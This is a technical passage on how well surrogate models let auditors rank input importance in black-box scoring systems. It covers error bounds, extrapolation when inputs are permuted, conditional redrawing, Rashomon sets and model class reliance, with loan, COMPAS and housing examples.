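| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.976 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| about 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 (impossible) | 0.5 |

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, GPT-6 Astra's copies of the stroke models reached an average R² of 0.976. Astra could query the models, so an auditor with only records would probably do worse. The inputs of a clinical model are also correlated, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But even with independent inputs, an auditor using an average copy could be sure of the order of two inputs only if their indices were at least 0.31 apart. Astra's copies were worst for the neural networks, one of which had the lowest average R² of any model, 0.923. With that R², the indices would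 have to be at least 0.55 apart.

Such high fidelity gives such weak limits because E contains a square root. Raising R² from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine-tenths of the unexplained variance but cuts E only from 0.32 to 0.10.

The last row uses the earlier rough estimate for the COMPAS copies fitted by Tan and colleagues. No two indices can differ by 1.41, so the theorem can't confirm the order of any pair. Even if prior offences had an index of 0.9 in such a copy, the true index could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. An input with no influence on the copy could account for half the variance in the real score.

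The number of inputs matters too, because Sobol indices can't add up to more than 1. The random forests that Hemenway and Wolfe fitted to the essay grades left 5 to 19 per cent of the variance unreproduced. For independent inputs, the required difference would be between 0.45 and 0.87, and at most two of the 61 measurements could have indices that far above the rest. Hemenway and Wolfe sensibly advise readers to treat the forests' importance patterns as a description of the behaviour that the forests captured, not as a full account of the grades, but the unreproduced variance is also large enough to change the order of most of the list.

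### Why the limit can't be tighter in general

Panin gives an example in which the error reaches the limit exactly. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and take

f = 0.5 z₁ + 0.866 z₂,
g = 0.75 z₁ + 0.433 z₂.

The squares of the coefficients in f are 0.25 and 0.75, which are also the two indices because they add up to 1. In the copy, the squares are 0.5625 and 0.1875, and dividing by their sum gives indices of 0.75 and 0.25, so the ranking of the two inputs is reversed. The copy's residual has variance 0.25, so R² is 0.75 and E is 0.5, and each index is wrong by exactly 0.5.

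The threshold in the 2E rule can barely be lowered either. With E = 0.1, the rule requires a difference of 0.2, but a two-input copy can have indices that differ by 0.199 even when the inputs' indices in the black box are equal. An auditor who knows only E can't rule out that case, so a stronger guarantee requires more information about the residual.

Most residuals cause smaller errors in the indices than these limits allow. Panin computed the limits for two standard test functions whose true indices have exact formulas. The limits usually overestimated the errors, especially for large samples, and were closest to the actual errors for indices near 0 or 1.

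Janon, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Asymptotic Normality and Efficiency of Two Sobol Index Estimators*, give a formula that explains the difference. Let δ = g − f be the copy's excess over the black box. When E is small, the copy's Sobol index minus the true one is approximately

2E × (r_j − S_j × r).

Here r is the correlation between the black box's output and the excess, and r_j is the correlation between the black box's output for one applicant and the excess for another who shares only input j. If the copy exaggerates every effect by the same proportion, r is 1 and r_j equals S_j, so the term in brackets is zero. If it exaggerates only the effect of input j, and that effect is linear, r and r_j both equal √S_j. The index then rises by 2E√S_j(1 − S_j), which is about 0.7E for an input that accounts for half the variance.

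When the bracket is zero, the remaining error is of order E², which for R² = 0.99 is 0.01 instead of 0.1. The auditor can't assume the bracket is zero, because it depends on the true indices and on how the residual varies with each input.

An auditor can use the records to lower the limit on the error in the indices by replacing 1 − R² with 1 minus the squared correlation between the copy's scores and the black box's. This works because adding a constant to the copy or multiplying it by a constant leaves its indices unchanged, and Panin's proof allows for the best such adjustment. For the copy g = 30 + f/2, the limit falls from 0.5 to zero. The substitution is valid for shares of variance but not for influence measured in points.

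A copy can give accurate indices even when its outputs are badly wrong. In another of Panin's examples, f = x₁ and the copy is sin(2πx₁), for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both functions depend only on x₁, so all their indices agree.

### More runs and more records

The auditor can run the copy on millions of redrawn applicants in little computing time, but doing so doesn't reduce this error. Janon, Nodet and Prieur distinguish sampling error, which comes from using a finite number of redraws, from metamodel error, which comes from using a copy. Janon, Klein and colleagues show that if a fixed copy's index differs from the true one, more runs bring the estimate closer to the copy's index but don't remove the difference. A narrow confidence interval computed only from reruns of the copy therefore doesn't show how large that difference is.

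More records can reduce the metamodel error, provided that the copy's class can represent the black box. Panin studies how fast this happens for copies that are sums of polynomials or sine waves. In the most favourable cases the mean squared error of an index shrinks at least as fast as

(n / ln n)^(−2p/d),

where n is the number of records, d is the number of inputs and p measures the smoothness of the black box. With p = 2 and 5 inputs, ten times as many records reduce this quantity about sixfold, ignoring the logarithm. With 20 inputs, they reduce it by a factor of only 1.6. A scoring model with sharp cut-offs is less smooth than this, so the guaranteed improvement would be slower still.

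### An interaction that the copy leaves out

A copy may also belong to a class that can't represent the black box, however many records the auditor has. Suppose a model has four independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

f = x₁ + 0.3 x₂x₃ + 0.2 x₄.

The auditor fits an additive copy, which is a sum of one curve per input. The best such copy is

g = x₁ + 0.2 x₄.

The copy has no term for x₂ or x₃ because the effect of each depends entirely on the other. Raising x₂ increases the output when x₃ is positive and decreases it when x₃ is negative. These effects cancel on average, so a curve for x₂ alone would be flat.

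The three terms of f are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 0.09 and 0.04, so f has variance 1.13. The residual is the middle term, so R² = 1 − 0.09/1.13 = 0.92. The total effects are as follows.

| Input | Total effect in black box | Total effect in copy |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.885 | 0.962 |
| x₂ | 0.080 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.080 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0.035 | 0.038 |

The copy gives x₂ no influence and ranks x₄ above it, although x₂ accounts for more than twice as much of the variance as x₄ in the black box.

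Suppose, in an audit, that x₂ is gender, coded 1 for men and −1 for women, and x₃ is time in the current job, coded 1 for long and −1 for short. The model then favours men among people with long service and women among people with short service. Men and women have the same average score, so comparing averages would not reveal this pattern. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, changing only the gender on the form would move every applicant's score by about 8.5 points, but an audit based on the additive copy would report that gender had no effect.

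The theorem's limits hold here, and the auditor could have used them to spot the problem. E is 0.28, so the order of two inputs is certain only if their indices in the copy differ by at least 0.56. The copy's index for x₁ is 0.92 higher than its index for x₄, which confirms that x₁ ranks first. Its indices for x₄ and x₂ differ by only 0.038, so the order of those two is uncertain. An input that the copy ignores can have a true index of up to E² = 0.080, which is exactly the total effect of x₂.

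The choice of index also matters. With independent inputs and enough records, the best additive copy reproduces the average effect of each input, so it also puts the Sobol indices in the right order. But the Sobol index of x₂, gender, is zero in the black box, so even an auditor with unlimited queries would miss its influence by ranking on Sobol indices alone. The total-effect index would reveal that influence in the black box but not in the additive copy.

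Omitted interactions can disturb the top of a ranking as well. The Ishigami function, one of Panin's two test functions, is

f = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁,

with each input spread evenly between −π and π. Its total effects are 0.56 for x₁, 0.44 for x₂ and 0.24 for x₃. The best additive copy has an R² of 0.76. It gives x₁ an index of 0.42, x₂ an index of 0.58 and x₃ an index of 0. Besides missing x₃ entirely, it puts x₂ above x₁, because much of the influence of x₁ comes from its interaction with x₃.

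A copy with terms for pairs of inputs, such as the iGAM with pairs that Tan and colleagues used, could represent the interactions in both examples. It would still leave out an interaction that existed only among three inputs. Even a random forest may miss one that contributes little to the variance.

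## Perturbed inputs unlike anything in the records

Panin's theorem assumes independent inputs, but the inputs on a loan form are usually correlated. Older applicants have worked longer, for example. When an auditor redraws one input and keeps the others fixed, the result may be a 22-year-old with 35 years of work experience. The records contain nobody like that, so they give no evidence of how the black box would score such a person. The copy still produces a score, but only by extrapolating its fitted pattern beyond the data, so the score reflects how the copy was built more than how the black box works.

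### An ignored input that ranks first

Suppose x₁ is an applicant's years of work experience and x₂ is age. Both are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The black box uses experience alone, while the copy mixes the two:

f = x₁,
g = 0.4 x₁ + 0.6 x₂.

The residual is 0.6(x₁ − x₂). In the records, x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, and their difference has a variance of 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1. The residual therefore has a variance of 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036. Since f has variance 1, R² is 1 − 0.036 = 0.964, and most auditors would accept the copy.

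The auditor now redraws each input in turn from the whole set of applicants. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 2, so the mean squared change in a linear model's output is twice the square of the input's coefficient.

| | Experience | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in black box | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared change in black box | 2 | 0 |
| Coefficient in copy | 0.4 | 0.6 |
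| Mean squared change in copy | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The copy ranks age first, although the black box ignores it. If the law forbids scoring on age, an auditor who trusted this ranking would accuse a lender that had complied. A copy can just as easily understate the effect of age. If the black box used age alone, the copy 0.6 x₁ + 0.4 x₂ would have the same R² of 0.964, but it would rank age second and show about a sixth of the true mean squared change for age.

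The held-out score does not reflect the surrogate's errors on altered applicants because these applicants differ so much from the recorded ones. The gap between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.32 in the records and 1.41 after redrawing. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, about half of the altered applicants have a gap wider than 0.95, compared with only 0.3 per cent of recorded applicants. The mean squared residual is 0.72 for altered applicants, 20 times its value in the records, and R² falls to 0.28.

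Because f is linear, ordinary least squares would recover f from exact records rather than produce this copy. But if experience is recorded with a random error of 0.38 standard deviations, least squares gives weights of about 0.40 for experience and 0.57 for age. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, also spreads weight over correlated inputs.

For copies of the form (1 − a)x₁ + a x₂, the ranking reverses once a exceeds one half, where R² is 0.975. If the correlation between the two inputs is 0.99, the ranking reverses at an R² of 0.995. The more strongly two inputs are correlated, the better a copy can fit while ranking them in the wrong order. Two models can also agree on every recorded input but differ elsewhere by design, because a developer can add a rule that affects only applicants unlike any in the records.

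### Panin's factor for mismatched records

An auditor who forgot that altered applicants follow a different distribution from the records would take the relative error, E, from the held-out records, where it is 0.19. The true total-effect indices are 1 for experience and 0 for age, but the copy's, computed with independently redrawn inputs, are 0.31 and 0.69. The copy's index for age is higher by 0.385, just over 2E (0.379), so the auditor would wrongly certify under the 2E rule that age ranks above experience. That index also far exceeds E², so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the black box uses age.

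For records that follow a different distribution, Panin replaces the limit with

error in an index ≤ d × (RMSE on the records) / (standard deviation of f over the altered inputs).

The factor d is the largest possible ratio of a function's root mean square over the altered inputs to its root mean square over the records. Its square is the largest ratio of any input combination's frequency among altered applicants to its frequency among recorded ones. If the two distributions are the same, d is 1 and the original theorem applies unchanged.

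With normal inputs, d is infinite in this example, so no R² below 1 gives a usable limit. Applicants one standard deviation above average in experience and one below average in age are already about 56 million times as common after redrawing as in the records, and the ratio grows without bound for more extreme combinations.

The factor d can be finite when inputs take only a few values. Suppose experience and age are each recorded as high or low, coded 1 and −1, with the same correlation. High experience and low age then occur together in 1.25 per cent of records and in 25 per cent of altered applicants, which is 20 times as often, so d is √20, or about 4.5. The limit becomes 4.5 × 0.19 = 0.85, and the actual error is 0.69. The auditor would need an R² of 0.9995 on the records to bring the limit down to 0.1.

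### How forests, networks and linear models extrapolate

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, study this problem for permutation importance, the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one input's column. They separate two effects. The first occurs even when the analyst knows the function exactly. Shuffling ignores how inputs are related, so measuring the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes gender involves pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The second occurs when the analyst has only a fitted estimate of the function, which may be badly wrong for such cases.

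Hooker and colleagues distinguish their concern from a "model audit", which studies the fitted model itself. An auditor who can query the black box can do this. But an auditor who perturbs a copy is studying an estimate of the black box, so the second effect applies in full.

Their main experiment uses ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the output

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise,

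where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Only x₁ and x₂ are correlated. Since all inputs have the same spread, the coefficients give the right ranking for shuffling one input at a time, whatever the correlation. x₁ and x₂ should tie with x₃, x₄ and x₅ and rank below x₉ and x₁₀. Hooker and colleagues found that the estimated importance of x₁ and x₂ was too high and that the bias grew with their correlation. An analyst who discarded the lowest-ranked inputs could keep both and drop inputs with larger coefficients.

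To find the cause, they fitted 100 random forests and 100 neural networks to a simpler case, in which y is x₁ plus noise and x₂ is correlated with x₁ but has no effect on y. This case is almost the same as the example of experience and age.

A tree divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average output of the records in each one. No recorded applicant is both young and highly experienced, so the rectangle for such a person must also cover other kinds of applicants. In some trees it includes older people with similar experience, whose scores are high, and in others it includes young people with little experience, whose scores are low. The forest averages the trees, so its output for this applicant depends on age even though y does not. Hooker and colleagues add that two correlated inputs carry a strong joint signal, which leads the trees to split on them more often. This helps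 explain why both inputs gain importance when they both have real effects.

The networks' predictions agreed near the data, but the standard deviation between them rose sharply away from it. When an analyst shuffles an input, the erratic predictions far from the data increase the error, which makes the input appear more influential than it is.

A linear model follows the same straight lines outside the range of the records as within it. Hooker and colleagues show that, under least squares, an input's permutation importance in such a model depends only on its coefficient and spread, so correlation with other inputs does not inflate it. This helps only if the coefficients are right. The copy of the lender's model in the example fails even though it is linear.

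In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input test 50 times with 2,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9. Their forests again exaggerated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but their networks did not, giving much the same values as when the inputs were independent. The networks and linear models had an R² of about 0.99 on new data, compared with 0.85 for the forests, so the networks may have had little error to magnify.

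The same team found nearly the opposite on Boston house prices, a data set with 506 rows and 13 inputs. A linear regression with terms for pairs of inputs had the highest test R², 0.92, but extrapolated worst. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large lots raised the model's mean squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices (84), so zoning ranked first. When Borgonovo and colleagues kept the shuffled values consistent with the other inputs, the error rose by only 0.72 and zoning became a minor input.

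They also computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by scoring many artificial mixtures of cases. The regression priced a house worth 8,800 dollars at 6,000, but it priced one of the mixtures for that house at about minus a million dollars. The forest was much less affected because its predictions are averages of recorded prices and can't fall outside their range. But a forest can still rank inputs wrongly within that range, as the ten-input test showed. An auditor therefore can't choose a safe kind of copy in advance or rely on held-out R² to identify one.

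### Redrawing an input to match the others

One remedy is conditional redrawing, which takes the new value from applicants who resemble this one in their other inputs. A 22-year-old might then be assigned two or five years of experience, but never 35. This requires a second model of how the inputs depend on one another, which the auditor can fit from the records without outputs from the black box.

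The simplest version sorts applicants into bins by the correlated inputs and shuffles values only within each bin. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, point out that with many correlated inputs, the bins must be so wide to contain enough people that shuffling within them causes extrapolation again. Another version predicts the input from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among applicants and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still create values outside the data, so they convert each column to a normal distribution by rank before these steps and convert it back afterwards. They prove that the altered rows then follow the same distribution as the original ones if the converted columns are jointly normal.

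The choice of second model can matter a great deal. In the Boston regression, knockoffs, a different way of generating consistent values, reduced the score for zoning only to 54, compared with 0.72 for the shuffled prediction errors.

Conditional redrawing doesn't necessarily correct the ranking either. If age and experience are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the variance of experience among people of the same age is only 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so redrawing produces only small changes.

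| Mean squared change or score | Experience | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, redrawn from all applicants | 2 | 0 |
| Copy, redrawn from all applicants | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Black box, redrawn conditionally | 0.195 | 0 |
| Copy, redrawn conditionally | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| Copy, redrawn conditionally and scored against the records | 0.078 | 0 |

The copy still ranks age first in the fourth row because its coefficients are still wrong, but the auditor can now tell that the order is uncertain. The altered applicants follow the same distribution as the records, so the held-out RMSE applies to them, and no influence can be wrong by more than √2 × 0.19 = 0.27. The copy's influences (the square roots of the values in the fourth row) are 0.18 and 0.26, so either input could rank first.

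The last row uses FairML's score, the change in squared error. With conditional redrawing, this score equals the mean product of the black box's change and the copy's change, as it does for independent inputs, so age scores zero.

### What conditional influence leaves out

More basically, conditional redrawing changes what the audit measures, even with full access to the black box. In the third row of the table, it reduces the mean squared change for experience from 2 to 0.195, because the measure now describes what experience adds once age is known. Zhu and Apley show that in a linear model with two correlated normal inputs, conditional redrawing multiplies each one's total effect by 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.95, an unrelated input with a third of the effect would rank higher.

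The ten-input test has the same feature. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate a correct conditional importance of 0.033 for x₁ and x₂ at a correlation of 0.9, compared with about 0.18 for x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficients. x₇ has half the coefficient but a higher importance than x₁ and x₂, at 0.044.

Hooker and colleagues recommend conditional methods because they avoid extrapolation. Zhu and Apley consider it just as serious a problem that these methods understate importance. For an audit of discrimination, Zhu and Apley have the stronger case. The regulator wants to know whether the score would change if only the applicant's age were different, but conditional redrawing permits only small changes in age that fit the other answers. A lender could also reduce the measured influence of age by adding more inputs that closely track it, without changing any applicant's score.

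A large gap between the two kinds of score can't by itself establish extrapolation error, although *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for biased importance scores, reports such a gap for two correlated inputs in a simulation and attributes it to extrapolation. In the lender example, the black box's own scores for experience are 2 and 0.195, a gap that arises without a copy.

### Refitting, and moving correlated inputs together

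An auditor can also avoid altered applicants by leaving out an input, fitting a new copy to the same recorded scores, and using the loss of fit to measure the input's importance. This correctly ranks experience above age, because a linear copy fitted to experience alone reproduces the black box exactly, while one fitted to age alone has an R² of 0.90.

The method used to measure importance can change a ranking on real data too. Hooker and colleagues fitted a random forest to hourly bicycle rentals with 14 inputs. Temperature seemed important when they shuffled its column and kept the same forest, but quite unimportant when they fitted a new forest to the shuffled data.

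Refitting, like conditional redrawing, assigns little importance to an input with a close substitute in the data. Hooker and colleagues show that the two methods measure the same quantity under squared error. If a black box used age alone, a copy refitted without age could use experience instead and would leave only a tenth of the variance in the black box's output unexplained.

Hooker and colleagues suggest removing correlated inputs in pairs and refitting. Redrawing them in pairs also helps, because if the auditor gives an applicant both the experience and the age of another person, the new pair exists in the records. The mean squared change is then 2 in the black box and 1.95 in the copy, so the copy is almost exactly right about the combined influence of experience and age, even though it couldn't separate the two. In a form with more inputs, the pair must still fit the rest of the application,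 so the auditor may need to redraw a larger group.

The records can then support the finding that the score depends strongly on experience, age or both. A regulator can't tell from this finding which one the lender uses, and that may be the point in dispute.

### Small moves near the records

Zhu and Apley's method, accumulated local effects, keeps each change to an input small. To study experience, the auditor divides its range into narrow intervals. The copy scores every applicant twice, with experience set to the lower and then the upper end of that applicant's interval. Adding up the differences interval by interval gives the effect of a large change in experience, although no altered applicant is far from a recorded one. Zhu and Apley measure an input's importance by the variance of its accumulated effects. In an additive model, this variance depends only on that input's own curve, so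 correlation with other inputs does not reduce it.

They report that the resulting rankings closely match those from ordinary shuffling when the model extrapolates well, and are more reliable when it extrapolates badly. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two measures of their own based on the same intervals. In the ten-input test, one gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as their coefficients imply, but the other produced a ranking far from the correct one.

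Small moves remove the errors that forests and networks make far from the data, but they don't correct a slope that is wrong within the data. The copy 0.4 x₁ + 0.6 x₂ has the same slopes everywhere, so this method gives experience an importance of 0.16 and age 0.36, and age still ranks first. Zhu and Apley aim to describe the model being analyzed, and these values are correct for the copy. But the auditor can barely distinguish this copy from the black box using the records.

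### Projection and obscuring

Depending on the data, FairML's projection may or may not produce rows that resemble the records. With normally distributed inputs, removing experience means fixing it at its average and subtracting 0.95 x₁ from age. The altered rows look like recorded applicants with average experience, so the copy doesn't have to extrapolate. Its scores, 1.00 for experience and 0.90 for age, match those the black box would give to two decimal places. Age scores 0.90 even though the black box ignores it, because the projection also counts indirect influence.

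The altered rows can contain values that are impossible on a real loan form, so the copy was trained on no records like them. If gender is coded 1 and −1, fixing it at its average may give every applicant a gender of 0. Subtracting a multiple of the gender column from the number of missed payments can leave someone with −0.3 missed payments.

Adler and colleagues use a different procedure, which they call obscuring. To remove gender, they change every other input so that it no longer reveals gender. For income, they find the value at each percentile among men and among women, take the median of those values, and assign it to the people at that percentile in both groups. With two groups, the median is the midpoint, so if the 80th percentile is 60,000 for men and 40,000 for women, everyone at the 80th percentile of either group is assigned 50,000. Each person keeps the same position within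 their group, but the two distributions become identical.

To remove a numerical input such as age, they first divide it into bins and treat the bins as groups. They then adjust the other inputs one at a time. They acknowledge that this may not remove all of the input's influence, since a combination of other inputs may still reveal it even when no single one does.

Obscuring can also move rows into gaps in the records. Adler and colleagues show that when two groups' values follow normal distributions with different averages, the adjusted values centre halfway between those averages. Many recorded applicants have values near that point if the groups overlap heavily, but few do if the groups barely overlap, and the procedure then moves almost everyone to where there are few records. The input also reveals most about gender when the groups barely overlap, so the copy is least reliable where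 indirect influence may be greatest.

Adler and colleagues' method also allows partial obscuring, which moves each value only a fraction of the way. The auditor can increase that fraction gradually and see how the copy's accuracy changes. Small fractions keep the rows closer to the records but leave some information about gender in place, so they don't measure gender's full influence.

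## Copies that fit equally well but rank the inputs differently

An auditor usually studies a single copy, although many others would fit the same records about as well. Some of these copies rely on different inputs and so rank them differently. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set consists of every model in a chosen class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error.

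The copy with the highest fidelity may lead the others by less than the margin of error in the held-out score, so picking it doesn't solve the problem. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) criticise the practice of choosing surrogates for engineering simulations on accuracy alone, since equally accurate surrogates can have completely different internal logic. They propose checking whether several surrogates give consistent explanations before relying on any of them.

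### How the seed, the penalty and the model class assign credit

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights, which a number called the seed determines. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five networks of the same design on 1,000 artificial records. The output was

y = −8 cos(x₁ − x₂) cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5 x₃ + noise,

so x₁ and x₂ have identical roles and a fourth input, x₄, has no effect. On test data the networks had an RMSE of 0.47 to 0.62. The output's standard deviation was 4.91, so R² was between 0.98 and 0.99.

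Laberge and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide each network's prediction for one case among the four inputs. All four inputs had the same value in that case, so x₁ and x₂ should have tied. Instead, x₂ received more credit than x₁ in four networks and less in the other. That network had the second-lowest error of the five, so an auditor could not dismiss it as a poor fit. Averaging the five networks reduced the RMSE to 0.42, but x₂ still received more credit (4.65) than x₁ (3.90).

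A penalty on complexity also shifts credit between inputs. In the earlier example, the black box scores applicants on experience alone, and experience has a correlation of 0.95 with age. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With exact records it gives these copies:

| Penalty (λ) | Coefficient for experience | Coefficient for age | R² |
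|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

The penalty is smaller for two moderate coefficients than for one large one, so it moves weight onto age. It never reverses the order of the two inputs here, but a strong penalty makes them look almost equally influential.

A limit on the number of inputs has the opposite effect. Suppose the black box averages experience and age, and the auditor allows the copy only one of them. The copy has an R² of 0.975 with either input, so small chance differences in the records determine which one gets all the credit. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 correlated inputs and models that can use only ten. Among the 1,000 best models it found, input 599 often appeared in place of input 600. The two had similar importance scores, which suggests that they were nearly interchangeable.

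Small decision trees can be even less stable. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks inputs by how much worse the trees perform without them, and compares the ranking from the single best tree with that from 10,000 near-best trees. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on one called anneal and −0.22 on one called bank. The ranking from the best 100 trees was much closer to that from all 10,000, with a tau of 0.59 on anneal and 0.64 on bank, so an auditor may not need so many trees to see most of the disagreement.

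These trees predict real outcomes, which vary partly by chance. A black box usually gives the same output for the same inputs, so fewer copies should fit its records equally well, provided the records include all of its inputs.

The model class limits which explanations of the records are possible. An additive copy can't assign credit to an interaction, and a random forest tends to split credit between correlated inputs even when a linear model would separate them. Refitting the same class with many seeds doesn't reveal either problem.

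### Every copy within a tolerance

The example of experience and age shows how much the ranking can vary within a small range of fidelity. The black box is f = x₁, and the candidate copies have the form

g = (1 − a) x₁ + a x₂.

The residual is a(x₁ − x₂), and x₁ − x₂ has a variance of 0.1 in the records, so the mean squared error is 0.1a². If the auditor accepts any copy with a mean squared error of up to 0.04, a can be anywhere from −0.63 to 0.63.

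| a | R² | Mean squared change for experience | Mean squared change for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.63 | 0.96 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.8 |

The order reverses once a exceeds 0.5, so the auditor can be sure of the order only by excluding every copy with an R² of 0.975 or less. This threshold stays the same if linear copies can have two coefficients that don't add up to 1. For a correlation of ρ, the threshold is (1 + ρ)/2, so it falls to 0.75 when ρ is 0.5.

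Here the best copy fits perfectly, and an auditor who knew that could discard the rest. On real records, even the best copy usually leaves some error, because its model class can't represent the black box exactly or because inputs are missing. The copy with the least error may then not be the one that uses the inputs the way the black box does. The tolerance is how much extra error the auditor will accept before ruling a copy out, and no formula gives the right value.

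### Model class reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this idea into a range for each input. They define a model's reliance on an input as

MR = (error after scrambling the input) / (error before scrambling it).

Scrambling an input means redrawing its values from the other records. A reliance of 1 means scrambling leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance among all models in the class whose error is within the tolerance. The same definition works for a group of inputs scrambled together.

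Retraining a few models and recording the extremes would understate the range of how much good models use an input, because training optimises fit, not how much or how little a model uses that input. Fisher and colleagues instead search for the extremes directly. For linear models and some flexible classes, they solve a series of standard optimisation problems to find limits that the range cannot exceed. They had no such method for neural networks.

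Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, using 3,373 defendants from Broward County whom the records list as African-American or Caucasian. Their models predicted the COMPAS score for violent recidivism from each defendant's similarity to 500 reference defendants. Race and sex formed one group of inputs, and age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony formed another. They set the tolerance at 10 per cent of the error and computed the results on the other 2,873 defendants.

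| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of one fitted model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Error after refitting without the group, as a ratio | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over all good models | 1.00–1.56 | 1.77–3.61 |
| 95% interval for the range | 1.00–1.73 | 1.62–3.96 |

In Fisher and colleagues' analysis, scrambling race and sex didn't raise the error of any good model in the class by more than 56 per cent. The single fitted model, with a reliance of 1.09, gives no such upper limit. They conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score, and matter less than the other group of inputs. The ranges for the two groups don't overlap, which supports that order, although their 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly.

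Fisher and colleagues penalise complexity in these models, and the penalty prevents any model in the class, good or bad, from exceeding the upper limit of 3.61. So COMPAS could rely on age, priors and the felony charge more heavily than that.

### When the range contains the black box's reliance

The range covers the black box only if the class contains a model that fits within the tolerance and relies on the input exactly as much as the black box does. Fisher and colleagues call this a "nearly correct model class". The class need not contain the black box itself, so this assumption is weaker than the usual one that the auditor has chosen the right type of model, but the auditor can't confirm it from the records.

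In a simulation, Fisher and colleagues fitted linear models to data with increasing amounts of curvature. At moderate curvature, their intervals still covered the true reliance at the intended rate, while intervals from ordinary refitting had begun to fail. With more curvature both methods failed, largely because no good linear model had the right reliance. Larger samples generally made the failures worse by narrowing the intervals around a wrong answer. The new intervals were typically two to four times as wide as those from ordinary refitting.

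The assumption can fail completely when the copies omit an interaction. For the earlier model f = x₁ + 0.3 x₂x₃ + 0.2 x₄, where x₂ is gender, the best additive copy has a mean squared error of 0.09. With a 10 per cent tolerance, the set includes additive copies with a gender coefficient of up to 0.095. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, gender's influence ranges from 0 to 1.9 points across these copies, but its true influence is 6 points. Every copy in the set understates gender's influence, so their agreement is not evidence about the black box.

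MR is also undefined for the black box itself. The black box reproduces its own recorded outputs without error, so its MR for any input it uses is a positive number divided by zero. The comparison with COMPAS therefore makes sense only for the part of the score that the recorded inputs can predict. In their simulations, Fisher and colleagues use such a target, the average output for given input values.

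The ratio can also mislead when a copy fits very well. In the example of experience and age, scrambling age multiplies the error by 20 for every copy in which a is not 0, whether a is 0.01 or 0.6. An auditor can avoid this problem by computing the range of the influence in points, which doesn't require dividing by the copy's error.

### Partial orders

Giving a separate range for each input's importance can hide trade-offs between inputs. With a tolerance of 0.04, some good copies give experience little influence and others give age none, but no good copy does both. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising near-equal models, describes an earlier kind of plot that shows such patterns by drawing each model as a dot, with the importance of two inputs on the axes. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists ranges, clouds of points and full distributions as ways to summarise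 importance over a Rashomon set, along with a method that keeps only consistent comparisons.

That last method comes from Laberge and colleagues. They rank one input as more important than another only if every good model does, and otherwise leave the pair unordered. The result is a partial order, which is a ranking with some pairs left open. Its comparisons can't contradict one another, because if all good models put missed payments above debt and debt above gender, they also all put missed payments above gender.

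In the test with five networks, the partial order places x₁ and x₂ above x₃ and leaves x₁ and x₂ unordered, which is correct because they have identical roles. It omits x₄ because its contribution was positive in some networks and negative in others. Two earlier methods, one averaging each input's contribution across the models and the other averaging its rank, both placed x₂ above x₁. The rank-averaging method also gave a consensus score of 0.87 out of 1 for these two inputs, which would have reassured an analyst about a false order. Laberge and colleagues prove that every comparison in their partial order also holds in both averaged rankings if the tolerance is wide enough to include all the models averaged.

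For linear models, the auditor can check all good copies at once with a formula. Let b̂ be the coefficients of the best copy, t the extra mean squared error allowed, and A the matrix of average products of the inputs. The coefficients b of the copies within the tolerance fill an ellipsoid, and any weighted sum of them, cᵀb, lies in the range

cᵀb̂ ± √(t × cᵀA⁻¹c).

For experience and age, with t = 0.04, the formula gives these ranges over all linear copies:

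| Coefficients | Best copy | Range over good copies |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 1 | 0.36 to 1.64 |
| Age | 0 | −0.64 to 0.64 |
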